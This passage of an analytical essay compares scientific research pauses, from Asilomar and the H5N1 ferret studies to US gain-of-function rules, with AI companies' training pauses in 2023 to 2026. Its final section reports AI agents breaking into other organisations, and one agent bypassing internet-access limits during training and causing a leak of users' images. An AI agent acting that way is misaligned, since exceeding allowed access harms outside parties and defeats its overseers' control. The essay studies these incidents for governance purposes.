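The flu pause was due to end in March 2012, but its signers had agreed to wait until the authorities clarified the safety conditions. US officials then drafted rules for funding the work, discussed them at a conference in December and took public comments until 10 January 2013. The health department was separately considering whether to make every laboratory with H5N1 register and meet special security requirements.

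The signers declared the pause over on 23 January, before either process had finished. They wrote that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others", CIDRAP News reported. They meant mainly that they had explained their research and that governments had had time to review their policies.

The signers also acknowledged that the research carried some danger, but argued that a transmissible H5N1 virus might emerge in nature anyway, so "the benefits of this research outweigh the risks". Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* quotes this passage. At the press conference, Kawaoka said that some of the changes his work had identified were already circulating in wild strains. That finding supports studying the virus, but it doesn't show how likely a laboratory accident was, which nobody had estimated independently.

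The signers excluded countries that had not yet decided on conditions for the work. The most important was the United States, so Kawaoka had to keep waiting, as did Fouchier for his NIH-funded work. Asked why the group had not waited for the Americans, Fouchier said it was unclear how long they would take. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about to give the public another 30 days to comment on the security requirements and had no target date for a decision.

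The exclusion made the declaration more responsible than telling everyone they could start again. It also let each government decide how strict to be. Canada required the highest level of laboratory containment for this work, while Fouchier planned to resume in the Netherlands at a lower level.

Ebright also complained to CIDRAP News that the World Health Organization and NIH had promised a broader discussion, like the one at Asilomar in 1975, and had not held it. The World Health Organization had a wider meeting on research open to misuse planned for 26 to 28 February, but the pause ended a month before it, whereas the scientists in 1975 met before they decided.

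US-funded work could resume from 21 February 2013, when the health department issued its framework for funding experiments that might make H5N1 transmissible between mammals. The wait had lasted weeks, as Fauci had predicted. A project could get money only if, among other things, the virus it would produce could plausibly arise in nature and no safer method would answer the same question. Both NIH and the department had to review the proposal. About 20 months later, the funding pause of October 2014 stopped much of the same work again.

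### The 2017 framework

In 2014 the government promised the kind of study that critics had said was missing a year earlier. It asked the NSABB to recommend a policy, and NIH commissioned a risk and benefit assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland. Gryphon estimated the risk from accidents and deliberate misuse, and compared enhanced viruses with natural ones. It found that only some kinds of experiment would add much to the risk of a pandemic.

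The NSABB used the assessment in its May 2016 recommendations, which concluded that most gain-of-function research needed no new oversight but that a small part needed special review before funding. The White House based guidance for government departments on these recommendations and issued it on 9 January 2017, eleven days before a change of president. The health department adopted its own framework eleven months later, which let NIH lift the pause on 19 December 2017.

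The framework covered enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. NIH explained that such a pathogen must be likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, be likely to cause serious illness or death, and result from someone making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. The framework applied to any pathogen that met these criteria, whereas the pause had named only influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. But the pause had covered work that made one of those viruses more harmful in any mammal, while the framework required the pathogen to be dangerous to humans. The same experiments could therefore fall under one policy and not the other.

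Reviewers first flagged any such experiment they spotted during ordinary peer review, but the flag could not affect the project's score. If NIH wanted to fund a project, its programme officials then decided whether the framework covered it and, if so, sent it to the health department. This made the final review more independent than anything in the funding pause, but the department saw only what NIH chose to send.

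NIH's December 2017 notice allowed researchers to apply for funding again but did not restart any particular experiment. The two flu projects that had lost funding in 2014 did not get it back until 2019.

### From review to prohibition

The 2017 framework applied only to the health department. In May 2024 the government issued a broader policy, to take effect a year later, which covered research open to misuse as well as pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It applied to every federal agency that funded such work. COGR, an association of American research universities, said universities were especially eager to see how NIH would apply the policy, because NIH funded most of the research it covered.

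On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, at least until the new policy was complete. The government released the new policy, dated 20 July 2026, on 28 July, more than ten months after the deadline.

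Federal agencies may no longer fund research on a biological agent if the research could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an extinct agent. NIH's announcement, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), called this the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. That seems right, although NIH told its grantees in 1976 not to begin certain recombinant DNA experiments.

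The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson interprets the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, and the wording supports him. If officials read it the same way, the American part of the work that flu researchers paused for 60 days in 2012 has ended permanently, unless someone other than the US government pays for it.

Projects that only have the potential to lead to one of the seven outcomes may still receive funding, but a new independent review body must first confirm that they fall outside the ban. The policy partly addresses the old complaint that "reasonably anticipated" was undefined. Under the policy, research has the potential for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. The ban itself depends on a "substantial risk", which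 the policy does not define.

Several provisions look like responses to the trouble over EcoHealth. A researcher whose work may have entered the prohibited area must stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours, whereas NIH had never defined "immediately" for EcoHealth. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal meets the definitions, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

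The funding agency alone decided what the 2014 pause covered, a weakness the review body also addresses. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, but the funding agencies set it up, and it can only make recommendations to them. Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), asked which gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. The EcoHealth case helps explain the gap more than how members should be chosen.

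The American Society for Microbiology had a more general objection, warning in CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead of taking the risk of a ban. The government says it is not prohibiting the development of essential medical products, but a laboratory whose vaccine work might make a virus slightly more harmful won't know whether that assurance covers it until the review body decides.

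The rules still largely do not apply to private funding. The U.S. Government concedes that stopping all such research would require a new law. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report their privately funded work of this kind every year, but those without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight.

### Whether the 2026 policy took effect

Press reports said the policy would be put into practice in mid-November 2026. This fits the 120-day deadline for agencies to publish their guidance, which fell on 17 November. The agencies were supposed to have set up the review body by 18 October. Another passage of the policy allows 180 days for guidance, until mid-January 2027, so officials could miss the November deadline and still claim to be on time.

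No agency appears to have announced the guidance or the review body by early December. The law firm Jones Day (2026) summarised the policy in a newsletter on 17 November and mentioned no guidance. This is weak evidence, since an agency might have acted without attracting much notice, but researchers would need to see the guidance to follow it.

The suspension under the 2025 order continues, so dangerous gain-of-function research gets no federal money in the meantime. The delay matters more for projects that might prove acceptable. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), everything its staff had identified as potentially dangerous stays paused until the agency sets its own requirements. NIH can process those projects only once the guidance and the review body exist. Some had by then been waiting since the middle of 2025.

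### Who judged the conditions

An end date is the easiest condition for an outsider to check. Of the three research pauses, only the one on H5N1 began with an end date, and the flu researchers dropped it within weeks, for the good reason that nobody had settled the safety conditions. The conditions that replaced it were much harder to check. An outsider could find out whether a government had announced rules for H5N1 work, but could hardly dispute the signers' claim that they had explained the benefits of their own research. Fouchier and Kawaoka, who wanted to resume, helped decide that the pause had achieved its aims.

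The scientists at Asilomar were also ruling on their own research. The Berg letter had asked for the hazards to be better evaluated or for adequate containment, and in February 1975 they had little more than a plan for containment. Berg later wrote that the participants had a stake in advancing the science and in setting the rules themselves. But they made the decision in front of reporters, who could describe the quarrels and criticise the result. They also kept the experiments they considered most dangerous on hold, which people who only wanted to get back to work would probably not have done.

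The 2014 pause could end only after the government published a policy, so anyone could check whether that condition had been met. But the government did not have to include anything specific in the policy, so a weak one would have ended the pause as readily as a strict one. The government had commissioned a risk assessment but never specified what level of risk would be low enough for the work to resume. The NIH officials who lifted the pause were not going to do the experiments themselves, though their agency had funded such work for years and defended its value.

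Officials can also change their own conditions. The 2025 order suspended the research until a new policy was complete, but when that policy finally appeared, it extended the suspension until guidance and a review body were also in place. Both additions are sensible, and outsiders can check whether they exist. But agencies lose little by being late, and the laboratories waiting for them cannot make them hurry.

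Of the groups that decided whether research should resume, only the Cambridge board was made up mostly of people who neither did the research nor funded it. It had no authority outside the city.

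## What the delays achieved and what they cost

The 1974 pause ended before anyone had tested the danger that prompted it. The evidence came more than two years later, and most of it was reassuring.

### The hazard experiments

In June 1977 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss K-12, the strain of *E. coli* in which biologists did most of their gene cloning. According to Fredrickson, the strain came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s, so it had lived in laboratories for about fifty years. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, reports the experts' consensus that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease.

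NIH virologists tested the cancer fear more directly. They put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into weakened *E. coli* to see whether the bacteria could pass the virus on to animals. In spring 1977, *Time* reported that "worst case" experiments with animal tumour viruses would begin that summer. The virologists reported in *Science* in 1979 that mice given the living bacteria did not become infected. Some preparations of the joined DNA did cause infections or tumours when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself.

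Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, thinks the virologists made the test too easy to pass. According to a column in Grist, she found a transcript of a 1976 planning meeting at NIH in which one participant admitted that using disease-causing bacteria made more scientific sense but was politically unwise. Another called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The column also claims that no major journal published the disturbing results, which is hard to reconcile with the papers in *Science*.

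Wright's complaint is fair if the aim was to find out how dangerous recombinant DNA could be in any bacterium. But most laboratories were using K-12, so a test on a hardier strain would have been less relevant to their work. The virologists tested a frightening gene in a weak host, so their result supports relaxing the rules for that host but not for every other one.

The Berg letter had asked scientists to defer this type of experiment, so those who observed the pause could not run the most direct test of whether it was necessary. The French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, whom Fredrickson quotes, asked how anyone could learn the truth without experimenting and "without taking a minimum of risk". The pause allowed time to write rules for taking that risk, but it produced almost no knowledge about the hazard.

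### What the absence of harm can prove

In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg recalled that he had deferred his experiment until he could be sure the risk was nonexistent. No experiment could have met that standard, but the safety record since then has come fairly close. *Asilomar '75* (2008), a blog post about the essay, quotes his claim that in countless experiments over 33 years, as far as anyone knew, "none has been a hazard to public health". An early review published by the National Academies also found that the alleged hazards had not materialised, though questions remained about deliberately releasing modified organisms into the environment.

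By the time of the conference, which he later called "the worst week of my life", Watson thought the alarm was unfounded. He turned out to be right about the danger, but the pause may still have been reasonable. Grace points out that people can reasonably prepare for a catastrophe they think is unlikely. If a biologist in 1974 saw a one in a thousand chance of an epidemic that would kill a million people, the expected loss was a thousand lives, and a seven-month delay seems worthwhile. At one in a billion, the same delay seems silly. Nobody then had much basis for choosing between the two estimates.

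A better complaint is that the scientists could have found a basis for judging the risk sooner. Grace notes that this often took expertise in virology, bacteriology and the spread of infectious disease, which the participants at Asilomar probably lacked. The experts at Falmouth had it, and some of what they knew about K-12 must have been available three years earlier. If Berg's committee had called them together in the autumn of 1974, the rules might have been lighter from the start. Watson could have criticized how scientists used the pause without objecting to the pause itself.

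The absence of harm does not show that the pause worked. Researchers later did most of the experiments it had delayed, many with few precautions by the early 1980s, and none is known to have caused harm. If the pause had prevented a disaster, some of those experiments should have caused one.

It is also uncertain how much the Asilomar precautions would have helped if the danger had been real. According to Grace, the weakened bacteria were hardier than their makers believed. She also imagines organisms that escape about once a month, and safety rules that halve the chance of an outbreak. The rules would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but if the organism could destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by about a month.

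### Safer laboratories and years of argument

The clearest benefit of the 1974 pause and the Asilomar conference was safer laboratory practice, which had little to do with recombinant DNA itself and which biologists also needed for work with natural germs. Fredrickson describes how scientists in advanced laboratories had previously handled viruses on open benches and run centrifuges that gave off a mist of *E. coli*. Berg and the Harvard geneticist George Church both told Grace that better physical safety was among the most important results of Asilomar. Some improvement would probably have come anyway, since scientists had already met in January 1973 over the hazards of tumour viruses, but the pause got the attention of many who would never have attended a meeting on safety.

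In his 2004 article, Berg put public trust first among the achievements. He thought that scientists had earned credibility by raising the alarm about their own work, and that this helped them avoid restrictive national laws. Talbot confirms that none of the bills in Congress reached the floor of either chamber. But the alarm had also given politicians a reason to write the bills. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations, with town meetings, hearings and attempts to stop the research through the courts. According to the magazine Distillations, Berg told a senator during those years that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". His later view may be fairer, since he knew by then how the dispute had ended, but it leaves out much of the trouble along the way.

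The pause probably delayed medicine very little, since it still allowed scientists to clone animal genes for products such as insulin. Berg recalls that drugs and other products took longer to arrive than scientists had predicted at the time of Asilomar, and he blames unexpected difficulties in manipulating genes. The restrictions that followed hindered research more than the pause did, especially for people like Watson who wanted to clone DNA from tumour viruses. Without the pause, the rules might have been milder, or a later scandal might have led to harsher ones, but nobody can say which with much confidence.

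### What the organisers left off the agenda

The organisers of Asilomar used the attention the pause had brought them to address laboratory accidents, and excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. Krimsky, the historian of the controversy, complained that they had looked mainly at the hazards of experiments that scientists wanted to do, and had ignored commercial and other uses of the technology.

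Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, summarise a broader critique by Ben Hurlbut, Sheila Jasanoff and others who study how societies govern science. Hurlbut argues that citizens should shape a technology according to a shared idea of the public good, instead of leaving it to the people who stand to profit. At Asilomar, experts defined the problem as one of containment and solved it themselves, while the public was expected to trust them. These critics would not consider the process a success even if its outcome had been perfectly safe.

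Berg replied in 2004 that gene therapy, genetic screening and modified crops were still far off at the time of the conference, while scientists were already planning the experiments that worried him. He and his colleagues assumed that the other issues would be addressed as they became "imminent and estimable". That was reasonable for gene therapy, which was years away. The argument is weaker for commerce, because Stanford had applied for its patent on recombinant DNA methods three months before the conference, and weaker still for weapons, because the Soviet Union went on to use genetic engineering in its biological weapons programme.

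But a wider agenda might well have wrecked the conference. The participants barely agreed on laboratory rules, and four days of argument about eugenics and germ warfare would probably have made agreement harder. A weapons session could also have concentrated on the wrong threat. Baltimore told Grace that natural germs are still more promising as weapons than artificial ones, and that worry about recombinant weapons probably drew attention away from them. The stronger criticism is that the organisers gave nobody the job of taking up the topics they had left out.

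Some organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference seem to have later accepted part of the critique. In 2000 many of the organisers joined historians, ethicists and lawyers at a follow-up workshop. Blue and Hogan report that participants thought the 1975 model no longer suited new technologies, partly because commercial interests had created conflicts that undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

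### A year without new ferret experiments

Both ferret papers came out during the H5N1 pause, so it delayed further experiments but not the spread of the findings. The pause did almost nothing to reduce the risk of misuse, which had been the main concern of most NSABB members in December 2011.

People who feared an accident gained more, since for a year the signers did no experiments with the viruses they had made. That postponed the risk, but whether it also reduced the risk depends on the rules governments wrote in the meantime. The US framework of February 2013 would probably have appeared anyway, because NIH was paying for the research and was under pressure to justify it, though the pause may have made the drafting calmer. Imperiale and Casadevall (2016), in *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*, note that work on flu transmission in ferrets continued in the years after the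 two papers.

Kawaoka argued that not doing the research was the greater risk. If a transmissible H5N1 virus emerged in nature first, a pause could lead to more deaths, because countries would be slower to recognise the virus and prepare vaccines and drugs. The World Health Organization (WHO) was worried about the two experiments but accepted part of this argument. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, the WHO expected that such studies could go ahead under appropriate conditions, because reducing the threat from H5N1 required more knowledge.

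Critics replied that the knowledge had not proved useful. Adam, Magee and colleagues (2017), in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain-of-function research?*, argued that the expected benefits "have yet to materialize" while the risks remained. *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* makes the narrower point that, among the successes listed by defenders of the field, no experiment that created or enhanced a potential pandemic pathogen had led to a product approved by the US drug regulator.

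Requiring an approved product is a demanding test of this research, because Kawaoka defended it partly as a way to recognise dangerous wild strains. Defenders could also fairly say that two pauses had blocked much of the follow-up work by 2017. But both papers had been public for five years by then, and anyone could have used them to improve surveillance or vaccines. Kawaoka's claim also depends on whether such research is more likely to prevent a pandemic or to start one, and he did not compare those chances.

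### Gryphon's estimate of the danger

The 2014 funding pause led to an attempt to compare the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. Gryphon Scientific received $1.1 million for the analysis and delivered 1,001 pages, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Its analysts compared modified viruses with natural ones and asked whether safer research could provide the same benefits.

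In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, Casagrande (2016) told the NSABB that a flu virus that spread as easily as a past pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of the people it infected would pose a greater pandemic risk than any natural strain yet identified. Every other combination of traits carried less risk than the natural flu virus of 1918. For bird flu, only greater transmissibility between people mattered much. This supports Lipsitch's complaint that the pause covered too much, and it suggests that the flu researchers had lost little by leaving deadlier H5N1 out of their own pause in 2012.

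Casagrande also thought that publishing more flu research of this kind would add little risk of misuse, because the methods were already in print. He was more worried about somebody deliberately releasing a virus from a laboratory. If such releases infected a member of the public just once every 50 to 200 years, they would pose as much risk as accidents, so he advised giving security as much attention as safety.

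The absolute risk from accidents was harder to estimate. For seasonal flu, Gryphon estimated that about 2% of infections caught in a laboratory would start a local outbreak and that about 20% of those outbreaks would become a pandemic, so about 0.4% of the infections would lead to a pandemic. To estimate how often laboratory workers became infected, the analysts assumed that three cases had gone unnoticed, since they knew of none in about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years. On that assumption, work in those laboratories would cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

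Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, objected that this was basically a guess. He doubted that so many laboratories had avoided infections, since a worker with flu would naturally assume it came from outside the laboratory. He also faulted Gryphon for ignoring accident records from laboratories working on other germs, including the CDC's own recent mishaps. He thought a figure in thousands of years made the research sound safe when a single failure could kill millions.

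Klotz showed this by applying Gryphon's figures to bird flu made transmissible between mammals:

- Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is 0.0015 a year for each laboratory. Gryphon rated a high-containment SARS laboratory at about 3% of that, or 0.000045.
- Multiplying by 0.4% gives a chance of 0.00000018 that one laboratory starts a pandemic in one year.
- A virus that infects a quarter of the world and kills 5% of those infected would cause about 90 million deaths.

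The product is about 16 expected deaths per laboratory per year. Klotz said that no ethics board would approve a study of human volunteers with that level of risk, and he wanted a ban.

Klotz's figure is as fragile as Gryphon's, because he took the 0.4% from seasonal flu and chose the death rate himself. Casagrande had warned the NSABB that nobody can convert spread between caged ferrets into spread between people in a city. But Klotz was right that judging a risk, even one with a tiny probability, requires multiplying the probability by the harm. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes from Gryphon's report a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident with such research in the United States causes a pandemic, and a toll of 4 to 80 million deaths from an escaped natural flu strain. Multiplying the low figures gives 80 expected deaths a year, and multiplying the high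 ones gives 80,000, a range so wide that a government could use it to defend almost any policy.

Klotz also doubted Gryphon's assumption that quarantine would contain SARS or MERS, citing the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Four years later a different coronavirus caused a pandemic that quarantine failed to stop. This makes his doubt look sensible, though it does not refute Gryphon's estimate for SARS and MERS.

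The assessment was useful despite these faults, because it showed the NSABB which few experiments deserved scrutiny. The analysts worked from publications, interviews and computer models, so they could have done it while the experiments continued. But nobody had paid for an assessment in the nearly three years between the ferret dispute and October 2014, when the funding stopped. The pause gave both researchers and officials a reason to want one.

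### The price of the funding pause

Eleven of the halted projects never got an exception, and Gryphon's findings suggest that some of the lost time mattered. Casagrande reported that work altering which animals a coronavirus can infect, or how sick it makes them, was critical for developing the laboratory animals that researchers use to test vaccines and drugs. NIH exempted some MERS research of this kind, which limited the damage. Nobody knows what the remaining projects would have found, so it is impossible to say whether they would have left the world better prepared for COVID-19.

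The pause delayed research for more than three years, but according to public accounts, the health department reviewed only three or four proposals in the first few years of the 2017 framework that replaced it. These included the two flu projects that had waited until 2019 for funding.

The NSABB had predicted that only a small part of the research would need special review, so the low number may mean it was right. Some researchers may also have avoided proposing work that would attract a review. But the number also depended on NIH, which had decided that the EcoHealth grant did not need to go to the department.

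## Pauses by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the first well-known call for a pause in AI. The open letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, for at least six months. No leading developer stopped. Three years later, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic began announcing pauses of their own.

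The later pauses covered particular stages of model development. A company first pretrains a model on a very large body of data, then usually improves it through reinforcement learning, by setting it tasks and rewarding success. The company then tests the model, lets its own staff use it, and eventually releases it to customers. A company can halt one of these stages and continue with the others, so "paused training" in a headline can mean different things.

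### A letter and a pledge

The people who signed the 2023 letter worried about how fast the models were improving, but they had no accident to cite. They called for a public, verifiable pause but named nobody to verify it and gave no way to measure whether one system was more powerful than another. A laboratory that wanted to comply would therefore have had to decide for itself which training to stop.

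Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly rejected the letter because he thought it missed technical nuances, according to Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks the idea was premature, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it "made little sense back then" because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thought researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

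This is a fair point about research on the models themselves. But companies and governments could have used the six months to agree, for example, on what a pause should cover and who could check it. They still had not settled either question in 2026, when some of the companies did want to slow down.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. One advantage of this pledge over most later pauses was that Anthropic described the trigger in advance, so outsiders could at least compare the pledge with what the company later did.

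Anthropic loosened the policy well before it dropped the pledge. The policy sorted models into safety levels, and in 2023 the company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections, without fully meeting that promise, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined the abilities that would put a model at level 4. Obsolete acknowledged this but pointed out that the company had originally promised to define the tests for warning signs too.

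In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition has some justification, because a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic might seldom have a lead big enough for the old pledge to apply.

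Anthropic does not appear to have paused any work under the pledge before dropping it in February 2026. The pledge would have paused only Anthropic's own work. Quartz (2026) reported that Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, told CNN in June 2026 that his situation was like being in a car with a gas pedal and no brake pedal, and that people might want a brake at some point.

Anthropic's remaining promise is vaguer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he believes people can build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who comments on AI in his newsletter thezvi, found no explanation of why Amodei believes this or why he expects he would notice if he were wrong. Unlike the 2023 pledge, which depended on safeguards that outsiders could ask about, the new promise depends on what the company's leaders believe.

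### The summer of 2026

A run of security incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, made the companies more willing to slow down. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude had broken into three unnamed organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by Meta in August and Google in September.

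Amodei conceded in his September essay that people could easily dismiss the Hugging Face attack because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He feared that a similar but more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He added that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

Some employees had begun to press for a slowdown by then. Ghaffary and Metz report in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that in late July more than 1,000 staff at the major AI companies signed a letter about the pace of development. In the passage that appears in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories asked for government support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate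 pause, and signing committed nobody to stopping any work. The letter showed that many people inside the companies thought the means of slowing down did not yet exist.

OpenAI announced a pause on 18 August, citing the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. In that time it tightened security in its research environments, staged more attacks on its own systems and expanded its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued.

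OpenAI described the slowdown in the past tense, writing "We temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The public probably learned of the two-week stop when it was over or nearly over. By then the post was mostly a report of what OpenAI had already done, and nobody outside the company could have caught it breaking the pause.

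The hold on the largest run was more like a promise, because OpenAI said that before resuming it would gather more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they behaved as people intended. But the company did not have to convince anyone else. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), ten days after announcing the hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, had reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety. That shift may have outlasted the pause, but a reader who saw only the headline would probably have imagined a longer pause.

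Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, the company reported that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Such environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic decided which ones counted as higher-risk and when they were safe to use again, so this pause was about as hard for outsiders to assess as OpenAI's.

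### OpenAI's wider stop in September

In the second week of September, Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow its development, perhaps together with other companies. He warned that some companies might not agree, according to people who spoke to Ghaffary and Metz. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recently written that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

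OpenAI stopped alone about two weeks later, after further incidents involving its agents. During training, one agent got round the company's limits on internet access and reached a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. Other incidents involved unauthorised access to government websites, according to the Turkish technology site Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*.

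The September pause was much wider than the one in August. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI was pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other runs in which those models could use tools such as a web browser. If OpenAI applied this as written, its researchers could do little with those models except talk to them.

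The chatbot incident came about a month after OpenAI announced its August improvements in security and monitoring, so those improvements were evidently not enough. Better monitoring may still have helped OpenAI notice the agent sooner, but outsiders can't judge that unless the company publishes more about the incident.

OpenAI set no end date for the pause. The Associated Press reported in September that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This condition is sensible, but outsiders cannot verify whether OpenAI has met it.

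It is unclear whether the September pause has ended. On 30 November, in a post titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable AI should become. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they cited the pause as evidence that they were serious and said it had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. They described the pause as something the company had done, which suggests that it was over. But Webtekno, covering the same post, said it was uncertain whether the pause was still in effect.

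More than nine weeks had passed by then. OpenAI has probably resumed at least some of the work, since it could hardly have left its best models almost idle for that long without customers, investors or staff noticing. It does not appear to have announced when it resumed or described the safeguards that made it confident enough to do so. Those details would be at least as useful to anyone trying to learn from the pause as the news that it had begun.

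On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reports. Customers can easily tell whether a company has kept such a promise, because they can see whether the model is available. But the company can keep training the model and using it internally, and the summer's break-ins had happened before release.

It is hard to judge from outside how much OpenAI gave up by stopping in September. Siddiqui (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was short of computing capacity at the time. Demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Training uses some of the same computers that serve customers, so OpenAI may have given up less than usual by pausing it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI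 stopped for this reason, and the incidents are enough to explain the decision.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic announced the longest of the pauses with a known minimum length. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to steal a trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident or credible concern about one prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

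Amodei would probably not call this a pause. In the same essay he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. In September he had explained that "pacing" did not mean halting training. The delay is still a pause by the definition that fits the biology cases, but it covers only one stage in the making of one model.

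Anthropic's smaller research projects continued. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in a note to the essay that this will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. The company moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It also began training its sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make theft harder.

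Other parts of the announcement may matter more than the six weeks. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic delayed the full use of one frontier model by its own staff and paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic also reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley argued that people who saw only a delay had missed several other sacrifices, especially the transfer of researchers. This seems right, because researchers who stay in their new jobs will keep improving safety after January, whereas the delay only moves the starting date.

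METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company that stopped completely for six weeks and worked at double speed for the other 46 weeks of the year would still make about 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate. Anthropic stopped much less than that, so the delay offsets only a small part of the acceleration that Amodei says worries him.

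The company also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, researchers may not use the model to help develop later ones, except for safety work. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors, which then help build the next ones.

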